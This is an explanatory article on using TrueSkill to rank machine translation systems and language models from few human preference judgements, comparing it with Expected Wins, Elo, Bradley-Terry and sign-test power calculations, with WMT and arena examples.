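# TrueSkill ratings for ranking systems from few human judgements, compared with significance tests

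## Ranking systems by people's preferences

TrueSkill is a method for rating competitors from the results of their games. Microsoft built it to match players of similar strength on Xbox Live, its online gaming service. It stores an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every game. Researchers have since used it to rank machine translation systems, game-playing programs and language models, treating a person's preference between two outputs as the result of a game. They adopted it mainly because it can often rank systems from fewer human judgements than older methods need. Such a ranking may not be enough to support the claim that one system is better than another. Scientists usually check such claims with a significance test, which measures how easily chance alone could have produced the observed difference.

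Several systems produce outputs for the same inputs, people say which outputs they prefer, and an organiser has to turn those preferences into a published ranking. The running example here is WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation that began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups translate a common set of texts, and WMT ranks the systems for each pair of languages. Automatic scores cost far less than human judgements, but WMT treats them as provisional. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that pick their final translation by re-ranking several candidates, and that the human evaluation will supersede them. The task description for WMT (2026) still specifies human evaluation.

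### Ranking five translations at once

Until 2016, WMT's official results came from relative ranking, in which judges compare translations with each other rather than rating each one on its own. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck et al., 2014) describes the procedure. The judge saw a source sentence, a human reference translation, and the outputs of five systems, unnamed and in random order. The judge then ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed.

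A judgement here means one person's verdict on two outputs for the same input, either that one is better or that they tie. A ranking of five outputs yields ten judgements, one for each pair. Suppose a judge ranks system B first, H second, A and F tied for third, and J last. B then beats the other four, H beats A, F and J, A and F tie, and each of them beats J, which makes nine wins and one tie. The distance between ranks doesn't matter, so J's loss to F counts the same whether the judge placed it one rank lower or two.

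This is a fast way to gather judgements. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that judges took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds to complete a set of three rankings. Each set gives thirty judgements, so each judgement took about ten seconds.

The ten judgements from one ranking are not independent, because one person made them in one sitting from one sentence, and misreading that sentence can spoil all ten. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, note that the models for ranking WMT's systems still treat them as independent. The 2016 totals also overstate the evidence because judges ranked distinct texts, and WMT copied each verdict to every system that had produced the same text. This copying raised the total from 324,990 judgements,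 ten for each of the 32,499 rankings, to 569,287.

### Scoring one translation at a time

In direct assessment, judges rate one translation at a time instead of comparing several. They move a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the translation conveys the meaning of the reference. Some judges are more generous than others, so WMT standardised each judge's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A system's result was the mean standardised score of its translations. WMT tried the method alongside relative ranking in 2016 and made it the main one in 2017 (Knowles, 2021, *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*).

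One reason for the switch was time. Graham (2016) estimated in *Direct Assessment* that 500 scored translations per system might be enough, which would take about two and a half hours of judging, compared with about eight for relative ranking. The other reason was fairness. In a five-way ranking, a system's wins depend partly on which four rivals are shown with it, and scoring each translation alone seemed to remove that luck.

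In the 2016 trial, system scores from relative ranking and direct assessment were also highly correlated, at 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, one very weak system can produce much of a correlation that high. For translation from Russian to English, the correlation was 0.961, and both methods put the same system last, a long way behind the rest. Yet a rule-based system from the company PROMT came ninth of ten by relative ranking and fifth by direct assessment.

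The judges also differed. Researchers did the ranking, while workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the scoring. WMT hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and threw out the scores of any worker who did not reliably score the damaged ones lower. This removed about half of the 341,520 scores for meaning.

When WMT began having judges score whole documents, a system's score again depended on luck in which other translations it was judged alongside. Different judges could see quite different mixtures of good and bad work, so standardising their scores removed real differences in quality as well as differences in the judges' generosity. In an example from Knowles, a judge gives a translation 50. If the other three scores in the batch are 25, 50 and 75, the translation's standardised score is 0. If they are 0, 25 and 75, it is 0.39,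 and if they are 25, 75 and 100, it is −0.39.

Some researchers therefore continued to support relative ranking. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, cite earlier evidence that judges agree more with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, when they rank outputs than when they score them on a scale. They also note a drawback, which is that a preference does not show how much better the preferred output is. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable*, returned to ranking because they had only three translations to compare and wanted judges to see the neighbouring sentences. They acknowledge that the effort of direct assessment grows more slowly than that of ranking as systems are added, which matters for WMT but hardly at all for three translations.

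### Why judgements run short

With *k* systems there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 systems make 10 pairs and 18 systems make 153. In its 2014 evaluation, WMT collected 21,130 judgements on five Czech-to-English translation systems, or about 2,100 per pair. It collected 54,660 judgements on 18 English-to-German systems, but only about 360 per pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues state that the number of judgements needed for a statistically significant ranking grows with the square of the number of systems.

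Many WMT entrants also differ little in quality because they start from the same training data and often the same software, so it takes many judgements to detect a difference between them.

Good judges are scarce as well. WMT asks each participating team to do a share of the judging, and in 2016 some 150 people spent 939 hours on it. In 2013 the organisers tried to make up for the shortage by paying workers on Mechanical Turk, who made about two thirds of that year's 942,840 judgements. Agreement between judges is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For English to Czech that year, kappa was 0.408 among researchers and 0.075 among the paid workers, so the paid workers' judgements for that pair were close to noise. The gap was smaller for the other language pairs, but researchers agreed more in all of them except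 Russian to English, where kappa was 0.324 among the paid workers and 0.315 among researchers.

In 2014 WMT went back to using only researchers as judges and collected 328,830 judgements, but kappa averaged only 0.367. Judging strong translations is harder still. In the study by Toral and colleagues, two professional translators reached a kappa of 0.254, and bilingual researchers with no training in translation reached 0.130. Organisers would most like to use professionals, but they are the most expensive judges.

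### Counting wins

The obvious way to rank systems is to count how often each one wins, but the organiser must first decide how to count ties. Until 2011 WMT counted a tie as a success for both systems, so a system's score was (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses). *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) showed that this choice could change the ranking. In the 2010 English-to-Czech contest, CU-BOJAR won or tied 65.6% of its judgements and PC-TRANS 62.1%. Counting only outright wins reversed the order, with 45.0% for CU-BOJAR and 49.4% for PC-TRANS. CU-BOJAR tied about a fifth of the time and PC-TRANS about an eighth, probably because PC-TRANS was a commercial product whose output looked less like that of other systems.

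Their remedy was to ignore ties and use wins / (wins + losses). On the percentages above, that gives 56.7% for CU-BOJAR and 56.6% for PC-TRANS, so the two systems are nearly tied, although there had seemed to be a winner either way.

WMT then adopted a refined version, Expected Wins, which works out the share of wins against each opponent separately and averages the shares. If *w*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times system *i* beat system *j*, then

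EW(*i*) = 1/(*k* − 1) × the sum, over every opponent *j*, of *w*(*i*, *j*) / (*w*(*i*, *j*) + *w*(*j*, *i*))

The result estimates the chance that system *i* beats an opponent picked at random, ignoring ties. If two systems tie 90 times in 100 and one of them wins 8 of the other 10, its share of wins is 0.80, the same as if it had won 80 to 20 with no ties. Sakaguchi and colleagues object that two systems should get similar scores if judges nearly always find them equivalent.

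A system's Expected Wins score also depends on which opponents it happens to have been compared with. Suppose judges preferred system A to system B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to system C in 360 of 400, but have not yet compared A with C. Each system's score is its average win rate over the opponents it has met. A scores 0.60, and B scores 0.65, the average of 0.40 against A and 0.90 against C. B ranks first because it has faced a weak opponent and A has not, even though judges preferred A more often when they compared the two directly.

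If the judges now compare A with C 20 times and A wins 19, A's average rises to 0.775 and it moves to the top. Ranking each system by the share of its judgements that it won would still put B first, because four fifths of B's judgements were against C.

| System | Expected Wins before A meets C | Expected Wins after A meets C | Plain share of wins after A meets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.66 |
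| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 |

Averaging over opponents corrects for uneven numbers of comparisons between pairs of systems, but not for pairs that were never compared. It also gives a share from 20 judgements the same weight as a share from 400, so a pair with few judgements can strongly affect the result. Uneven comparisons also affected WMT's results before 2012, when it included the human reference translation as an extra competitor. The reference won or tied about 96% of the time, so systems that happened to be compared with it more often were at an unfair disadvantage.

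An organiser who has collected judgements therefore has two questions to answer. The first is how to order the systems when they have faced opponents of different strength and when preferences may be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) treats this as a search for the order that contradicts as little of the pairwise evidence as possible. TrueSkill instead infers a skill for each system and sorts by it. The second question is which differences in the order are real. B's lead of 0.65 to 0.60 vanished after 20 more judgements, which an organiser could not have predicted from the two scores alone.

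## The TrueSkill rating and how one judgement changes it

Unlike an Expected Wins score, a TrueSkill rating carries a measure of its own uncertainty. The method descends from chess ratings.

### From chess to Xbox Live

In 1959 Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, worked out a rating system that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Each player has a single number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them. After the game both numbers move:

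change in rating = K × (actual result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. With K = 24, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 12 points, and a player who had a 90% chance of winning and wins gains 2.4. The loser's rating falls by the same amount.

The same K has to suit newcomers and veterans. A large K finds a newcomer's level quickly, but it also lets single games change everyone's rating a lot. A small K gives steadier ratings, but they can take more than 100 games to reach a player's true level, according to *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006), an article for game developers. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman addressed this with Glicko, which stores a mean and a variance for each player, so that ratings change more for players whose skill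 is less certain.

Winn's *Meeting Your Match*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, names three problems that Xbox Live had and chess did not: luck can favour the weaker player, new players need a sensible rating after only a few games, and the result of a team game shows only which team won. Many Xbox games also have more than two sides, and Elo and Glicko were both designed for two.

*TrueSkill* (2006), by the Microsoft researchers Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the rating method that the Xbox 360 launched with in November 2005. Microsoft Research says the method's primary purpose is to minimise the number of games needed to find out a player's skill, so that the service can arrange even matches. An organiser with few judges similarly wants to rate systems from as few judgements as possible.

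### Skill, performance and draws

TrueSkill assumes that each player has a skill and that the player's performance in any one game varies around it, following a bell curve with standard deviation β, the performance noise. If the two performances differ by less than the draw margin ε, the game is a draw. Otherwise, the player with the higher performance wins, and the size of the win has no effect. For translation systems, skill is a system's general quality, and performance is how good one output looked to one judge, so β covers awkward sentences, careless judges and disagreements of taste.

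If the two skills *s*₁ and *s*₂ were known, and draws were impossible, player 1 would win with probability

Φ((*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (√2 × β))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. A skill gap equal to β gives the better player a 76% chance of winning.

TrueSkill represents each player's unknown skill as a probability distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On Xbox Live, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, which puts the skill almost certainly between 0 and 50. The performance noise β is 25/6, or about 4.17. Xbox leaderboards show μ − 3σ, so a new player starts at 0 and rises by winning or by playing enough for σ to fall.

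The scale is arbitrary, but the ratio of σ to β matters. With the Xbox values, the model predicts that the better of two randomly chosen newcomers will win about 85% of their games. That may suit a console game, but it is too high for a contest between translation systems built from the same data and software. In such a contest, the Xbox values make each judgement move the ratings too far and shrink σ too fast.

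Herbrich and colleagues set the draw margin, ε, from the share of games that end in draws. If equally skilled players draw 10% of the time, ε is about 0.74 on the Xbox scale.

### One judgement, worked through

After each game TrueSkill applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old belief at each possible skill by the probability that a player of that skill would have produced the result. The new curve is slightly lopsided, so TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. For two players and no draws this reduces to a few formulas, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out in a convenient form. With the winner as player 1 and the loser as player 2:

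- *c* = √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²)
- *t* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / *c*
- new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁² / *c*) × V(*t*)
- new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂² / *c*) × V(*t*)
- new σ₁² = σ₁² × (1 − (σ₁² / *c*²) × W(*t*)), and likewise for player 2 with σ₂

The quantity *c* measures the total uncertainty about the gap between the two performances, combining the noise in both performances with the uncertainty about both skills. The value *t* is the winner's lead before the game divided by *c*, so it is negative when the underdog wins. V(*t*) is φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*), where φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*. V(*t*) is close to 0 when a strong favourite wins and grows with the size of an upset. W(*t*) is V(*t*) × (V(*t*) + *t*), which always lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much σ shrinks.

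Suppose a judge prefers system A to system B, and both are new. Then *c* = √(34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4) = 13.18 and *t* = 0, which gives V = 0.798 and W = 0.637. Each mean moves by 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2, so A's mean rises to 29.2 and B's falls to 20.8. Each variance falls from 69.4 to 69.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.637) = 51.8, so σ is 7.19 for both.

The model now gives A a 76% chance of winning the next judgement. Each mean moves by 1.8 if A wins (V = 0.405) and by 5.7 if B wins (V = 1.302).

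| | μ of A | μ of B | σ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any judgement | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.33 |
| After A beats B | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 |
| If A then beats B again | 31.0 | 19.0 | 6.56 |
| If B beats A instead | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.08 |

The upset also shrinks σ more than the expected win does, because a result that the model already predicted adds little information.

How far each player's rating moves depends on that player's own σ². Suppose a newcomer with σ = 8.33 beats an established system with σ = 1, and both have μ = 25. The newcomer gains 5.4 points and the established system loses less than 0.1. In Elo, with the same K for every player, both ratings would move by the same amount.

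Draws need slightly different formulas. After a win, the winner's lead shrinks by ε before entering V and W, because the winner must have been ahead by more than the draw margin. After a draw, the two means move towards each other. If they were already equal they stay put, but σ still falls. With the margin set for 10% draws, a draw between two newcomers cuts σ from 8.33 to 6.46, while a win cuts it only to 7.17. A win shows only who was ahead, whereas a draw shows that the two performances were almost the same. (Microsoft Research's online description says that such a draw leaves the uncertainty unchanged, but the formulas in the 2006 paper give the lower figure.)

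TrueSkill counts a tie as evidence that two systems are close, which partly answers the complaint that Expected Wins throws ties away. But ties may be weaker evidence than TrueSkill's model implies. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) compared several rating systems on people's votes between language models. Skipping the update after every tie improved Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko, by 0.7% on average, while skipping updates at random did not help. Some users drop ties from TrueSkill altogether, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) does.

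Software often gives slightly different numbers from the worked example. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) lists the usual defaults, which add a 10% draw rate and a small allowance for change in skill between games. With those settings, the two systems' ratings after the first win are 29.4 and 20.6 instead of 29.2 and 20.8.

### Teams and games with many players

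For team games, TrueSkill adds up the members' performances and compares the totals. After the game, it divides the gain or loss among the members in proportion to their variances, so the rating of the player whose skill is least certain changes most. If two players always play together, no number of games can distinguish their individual skills. Microsoft Research compares this to weighing objects on a balance, two on each side, where finding the individual weights requires changing the pairs.

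Team results also give little information about each player. Microsoft Research estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to find skill levels in one-against-one play and at least 91 in games between two teams of eight, and says the real number can be up to three times higher.

When more than two players or teams compete, TrueSkill compares each with the next in the finishing order, first with second, second with third and so on, and repeats the calculation until the ratings stop changing. In Microsoft Research's example, eight newcomers play one game. The winner's rating becomes μ = 36.8 with σ = 5.75, and the fourth-place player's becomes μ = 26.3 with σ = 4.87. The winner's σ is larger because the game puts no upper limit on the winner's skill, while the fourth-place player finished below some players and above others.

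A WMT judge's ranking of five translations has the same form as the result of a five-player game. If an organiser treats the ranking as one game, each translation has a single performance, which counts in all its comparisons. If the organiser splits the ranking into ten pairwise judgements, the model draws new performances for each one and so treats the ten judgements as independent.

### The tests on Halo 2

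Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on thousands of results from the trial release of the shooting game Halo 2. Both systems predicted the order of the teams before each game, and the error rate is the share of teams a system put in the wrong order. The error rate is hard to interpret on its own, because even perfect ratings cannot predict a game between equals. So the researchers also had each system pick the 20% of games it considered most evenly matched, and had the other system predict them. If the games were close, the other system should have done badly.

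| Type of game | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on the games TrueSkill found closest | TrueSkill, on the games Elo found closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, each alone | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Four against four | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| One against one | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Eight against eight | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

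Over all games, TrueSkill's advantage over Elo is small, and it did slightly worse in four-against-four play. The difference is much clearer in the contest, where each system predicts the games that the other rated as close. In one-against-one play, Elo's error was 33.24% on all games and 40.57% on the games that TrueSkill rated as close. TrueSkill's error on the games that Elo rated as close was 30.83%, lower than its error on all games, so many of those games were not close.

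The researchers also checked whether the games each system predicted would be closest ended in draws. TrueSkill did better than Elo in one-on-one games and in games where eight players competed individually, but worse in four-against-four games. They suggest this is because most four-against-four games were Capture the Flag, where a team's performance may not be the sum of its members' performances.

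TrueSkill's ratings also converged faster than Elo's. Herbrich and colleagues plotted the ratings of two of the best players, and TrueSkill's reached the players' level after about ten games, while Elo's were still rising. Two hand-picked players are weak evidence, but Graepel and Herbrich report the same pattern for the whole population. TrueSkill's ratings had spread out while Elo's were still clustered around the starting value of 25, and the two distributions began to agree only among players with at least 50 games.

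Much of that gap comes from the Elo setting. The tests used the equivalent of K = 24, which raises the winner of a game between equals by about 0.26 points on the Xbox scale. A newcomer's first win in TrueSkill adds 4.2. Graepel and Herbrich acknowledge that Elo would do better if its steps shrank as a player played more games. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that TrueSkill beats Elo with a fixed K than that it beats every form of Elo. The 2006 paper also calls TrueSkill "significantly better" at predicting close games but reports no significance test.

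### Why the order of judgements matters

In the worked example, A and B won one judgement each, but B finished 3.1 points ahead because its win came last. In the opposite order, A would have led by the same amount. This order dependence is partly deliberate when TrueSkill rates players. Microsoft Research tells gamers that against opponents of equal skill "a late win counts more than an early win."

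A TrueSkill rating can get stuck when a player improves. In *Allowing the skills to vary*, Winn describes a trial in which some players' ratings stayed low although the players had got much better. He reproduced the fault with simulated games among 100 players, only one of whom improved. In a model with fixed skills, σ, the uncertainty about a player's skill, became so small for that player that new results hardly changed the rating. Increasing σ slightly before every game, to allow for a change in skill since the last one, let the estimate keep up with the player.

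A translation system does not improve during an evaluation, because its outputs exist before judging starts. Widening σ therefore only reduces the influence of earlier judgements. At the usual setting, which adds 25/300 of a point of drift per game, σ settles at about 0.8 between evenly matched systems, however many judgements are collected. Each judgement loses roughly 1% of its influence with every later one, so only about a tenth remains after 200 more. Each system in WMT's 2014 English-to-German contest took part in about 6,000 judgements, and the last few hundred would largely have decided its rating. An organiser ranking finished outputs can avoid this by setting the drift to zero.

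That does not remove order dependence, because the worked example had no drift. With fixed skills, an exact calculation would leave A and B both at 25 after one win each. TrueSkill gives a different result because it replaces a lopsided curve with a bell curve and stores each system's rating separately. After A beats B, the two skills are linked, so if B proves better than its estimate, A probably is too. Separate ratings lose that link, so TrueSkill overestimates the uncertainty in the gap between A and B and changes the ratings too much after the next result. If it kept the link and still used bell curves, B's lead would be about 0.9 points instead of 3.1.

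The effect is largest early, when σ and the updates are large. B's lead of 3.1 is also only about half its σ of 6.08, so the ratings do not support a firm conclusion about which system is better, even though a table sorted by μ would put B first.

Later users deal with this by shuffling the judgements and averaging the ratings over several runs. Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context*, asked crowd workers which of two sentences was harder and ranked 120 sentences by the average of 50 TrueSkill runs. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, ranked 42 phrases that radiologists use to express doubt, such as "probably" and "cannot be excluded". Four language models made 8,610 comparisons each, and the researchers averaged μ over ten random orders.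 In the example of A and B, averaging over the two possible orders gives 25 for both, which is the exact answer. The extra runs take more computing time but no more judgements.

### Bradley-Terry, which ignores order

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fitting one strength θ per system to all the judgements together. It assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

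and a computer finds the strengths that make the observed judgements most probable. Elo ratings rest on nearly the same model. *The Player Kernel* (2016) describes Elo as Bradley-Terry with a simple rule that updates the strengths after each game, where a full fit returns to all the games at once. TrueSkill's curve for the chance of winning has a slightly different shape, but the difference is minor in practice.

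Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of each system's opponents. In the earlier example, where judges had preferred A to B and B to C but had not yet compared A with C, Expected Wins ranked B first. Bradley-Terry rates A 0.41 above B and B 2.20 above C, so it ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C 93% of the time. A then won 95% of its 20 comparisons with C.

With very few judgements, a system may have won all of its comparisons, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit then gives it infinite strength because no finite value fits as well. TrueSkill's starting belief keeps its ratings finite. The Bradley-Terry fit also has no counterpart to σ, so users estimate the uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare systems that answer questions from the scientific literature, refits it 100 times. It uses Bradley-Terry rather than Elo because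 Elo's ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons.

Only differences between strengths have meaning, because adding the same number to every θ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The user therefore has to choose a reference point. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated language models on their chess games with Bradley-Terry and set the weakest model to 0. Another user might fix the average instead.

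The choice of rating method often has little effect on the final ranking. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill gave similar results, with slightly different numbers, in almost all of its experiments. *Better than Average* (2021) compared Bradley-Terry, Elo and TrueSkill on language-processing systems and found that some disagreements remained, but did not settle which to use.

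### TrueSkill in language-model tournaments

Several tournaments in 2025 used TrueSkill to rank language models or versions of one. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), by Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, the models set each other programming questions. Six models started at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and each of 50 rounds updated the ratings of every pair. The paper tried two rules for deciding a win. Under the first, the model with the higher chance of answering a question correctly won, and a difference of less than 0.05 was a draw. Under the second, each model passed or failed at a threshold of 0.55, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 both passed and so drew. The first rule separated the models more clearly because it discarded less information.

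Their experiment with four models compared five ways of informing the models about earlier rounds. The same model finished first and the same one finished last every time. The ratings were averages over the last 100 updates, which smooths out the jumps from single results but, unlike shuffling, still gives the end of the tournament extra weight.

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) rated 50 players in a strategy game, all language models with different personality prompts. It paired them at random for 49 rounds, or 1,225 games, and ran two such tournaments for each of two kinds of player. Repeating a tournament tests more than reshuffling its results, because chance affects the outcomes of the games as well as their order.

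*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) compared the ranking methods. Eleven models debated 50 exam questions in pairs. One defended the official answer and the other argued for an alternative, and then they swapped roles. OpenAI's GPT-4o, itself one of the eleven, judged all 5,500 debates. Cao and Zhao wanted scores that would stay stable when someone added a new model. They rejected Elo because it depends on the order of the matches, and Bradley-Terry because, they said, one new model could shift the old scores drastically. For example, when they added a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score went from 1963 to 1981, while its TrueSkill score went only from 492.0 to 489.4.

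| Model | Bradley-Terry before | After | Change | TrueSkill before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1963 | 1981 | +18 | 492.0 | 489.4 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1881 | 1904 | +23 | 468.1 | 468.2 | +0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 1731 | 1755 | +24 | 447.8 | 447.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1243 | 1271 | +28 | 326.3 | 326.5 | +0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1015 | 1039 | +24 | 281.7 | 281.8 | +0.1 |

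Their scores do not support this argument. Nine of the eleven Bradley-Terry scores rose by 23 or 24 points, which left the gaps between those nine models almost unchanged. The scores rose because the scale fixes the average at 1500 both before and after the new model joins. The new model scored 1244, 256 below the average, so the other eleven had to rise by about 23 points on average to compensate. If Cao and Zhao had held the average of the original eleven at 1500, those nine would have moved by less than one point.

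The gaps between models give a fairer comparison. DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82 to 77 points (6%) under Bradley-Terry and from 23.9 to 21.2 (11%) under TrueSkill. TrueSkill's ratings look steadier partly because they span a narrower range, about 210 points from the best model to the worst, against about 950 for Bradley-Terry. TrueSkill did keep Llama 3.1 8B steadier, since that model rose about 5 points more than the others under Bradley-Terry. The two methods ranked the original eleven models in the same order, both before and after the new model was added, and gave the new model the same rank.

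TrueSkill has a practical advantage when systems join one at a time. *GitRanking* (2022) used it to rank software topics because adding an item doesn't require recalculating the existing scores. If an established system has a small σ, its rating hardly changes when it is compared with a newcomer, as in the earlier example where the newcomer gained 5.4 points. But the small σ also makes an early mistake slow to correct. A Bradley-Terry user can get similar stability by holding the old strengths fixed and fitting only the new one.

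## What a significance test asks, and how many judgements it needs

A significance test is the usual way to decide which differences in a ranking are real. For two systems, it uses only the judgements that compare them directly.

### The sign test

Suppose judges compare systems A and B 100 times, with no ties, and prefer A 60 times. The null hypothesis is that judges have no preference overall, so each judgement is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test calculates how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven as 60 to 40.

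A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.028. A result of 60 to 40 in favour of B would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the probability to give a p-value of 0.057.

By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a difference significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. At this 5% level, someone who tests pairs of equally good systems will wrongly report a difference at most one time in twenty. A result of 60 to 40 just misses the threshold, while 61 to 39, with a p-value of 0.035, passes it, even though the evidence is nearly the same.

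The p-value of 0.057 means that if the systems were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time. It isn't the chance that the systems are equally good, which also depends on how plausible equality was before the judging. The test doesn't take that into account.

Two systems may still differ when a test finds no significant difference. If judges prefer A in 11 of 20 judgements, the p-value is 0.82, but the data fit any true preference rate for A from 32% to 77%. A significant difference can also be small. If A wins 10,200 of 20,000 judgements, the p-value is about 0.005, although judges prefer A only 51% of the time.

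### Two ways to treat ties

Researchers usually drop ties. If judges prefer A 60 times, prefer B 40 times and call 50 pairs equal, the researcher tests 60 out of 100 and gets 0.057 again. Alternatively, each tie can count as half a win for each system, which gives A 85 out of 150 and a p-value of 0.12. Läubli and colleagues, who used the sign test to compare machine translations with professional ones, tried both methods and reached the same significance levels.

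Dropping ties and splitting them evenly between the systems can give very different p-values when ties are common. Suppose 1,000 judgements produce 900 ties, 62 wins for A and 38 for B. The p-value is 0.02 if the ties are dropped and 0.47 if they are split. Dropping them tests whether A wins more often when judges have a preference, but hides the fact that judges usually have none. Splitting them gives A an overall share of 51.2%, which describes the systems better, but makes the test too cautious. The calculation treats each tie as a coin toss that could have gone either way, although a tie always adds exactly half a point to each side. A researcher can avoid both problems by testing only the untied judgements and reporting the number of ties with the result.

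Unlike Expected Wins, the sign test accounts for the number of untied judgements. For example, 8 wins in 10 and 80 wins in 100 get the same Expected Wins score, but their sign test p-values are 0.11 and about one in a billion.

### Power

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems where 65% of people prefer the second. With 100 judgements, the power is just over 80%. With 25, it is about 30%, so most studies of that size would miss the difference.

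The few small studies that find a significant difference exaggerate it. With 25 judgements, a system needs at least 18 wins, or 72%, to be significantly better. Every significant result in favour of the better system therefore overstates its true win rate of 65%.

The number of judgements needed for 80% power depends on how much a share of wins varies by chance. Let *p* be the true share of untied judgements that A wins, *d* the margin *p* − 0.5, and *n* the number of untied judgements.

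- If judges had no preference, A's observed share would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to be 1.96 standard deviations away from 0.5, which is 0.98/√*n*.
- In truth, A's observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n*. It has an 80% chance of being higher than 0.84 standard deviations below *p*.

For 80% power, these two points must coincide, which gives

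*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / *d*)²

If A wins 60% of the time, the square root is 0.49 and the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 judgements. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True share of wins for the better system | Untied judgements for 80% power | Untied judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
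| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. At the WMT pace of about ten seconds per judgement, detecting an 80% preference takes a little over three minutes of judging and detecting a 55% preference takes more than two hours, and ties increase both times.

Other published figures are close to these. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a simpler formula that replaces the square root with 0.5. It gives about 22, 196 and 785 judgements for shares of 80%, 60% and 55%.

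Lee also measured how close real contests are. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 untied votes. In the typical pair, the better model won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would have been enough for 90% power. But in six pairs the better model won 60% of the time or less, and the typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. Pairs this close were about as common in comparisons of generated images (14%) and much more common for computer code (41%).

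A researcher has to guess the margin before knowing how many judgements to collect. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgements. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies that the full study needs about 731 for 90% power. But a pilot that small is a poor guide, because its result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 42% to 70%. The real requirement could be as low as about 70 or far above 731. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter is safer. Card and colleagues recommend calculating the power for a range of possible differences.

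The researcher also has to fix the number of judgements in advance. Stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 leads to false differences more often than the 5% level allows, unless the test is designed for stopping at any time.

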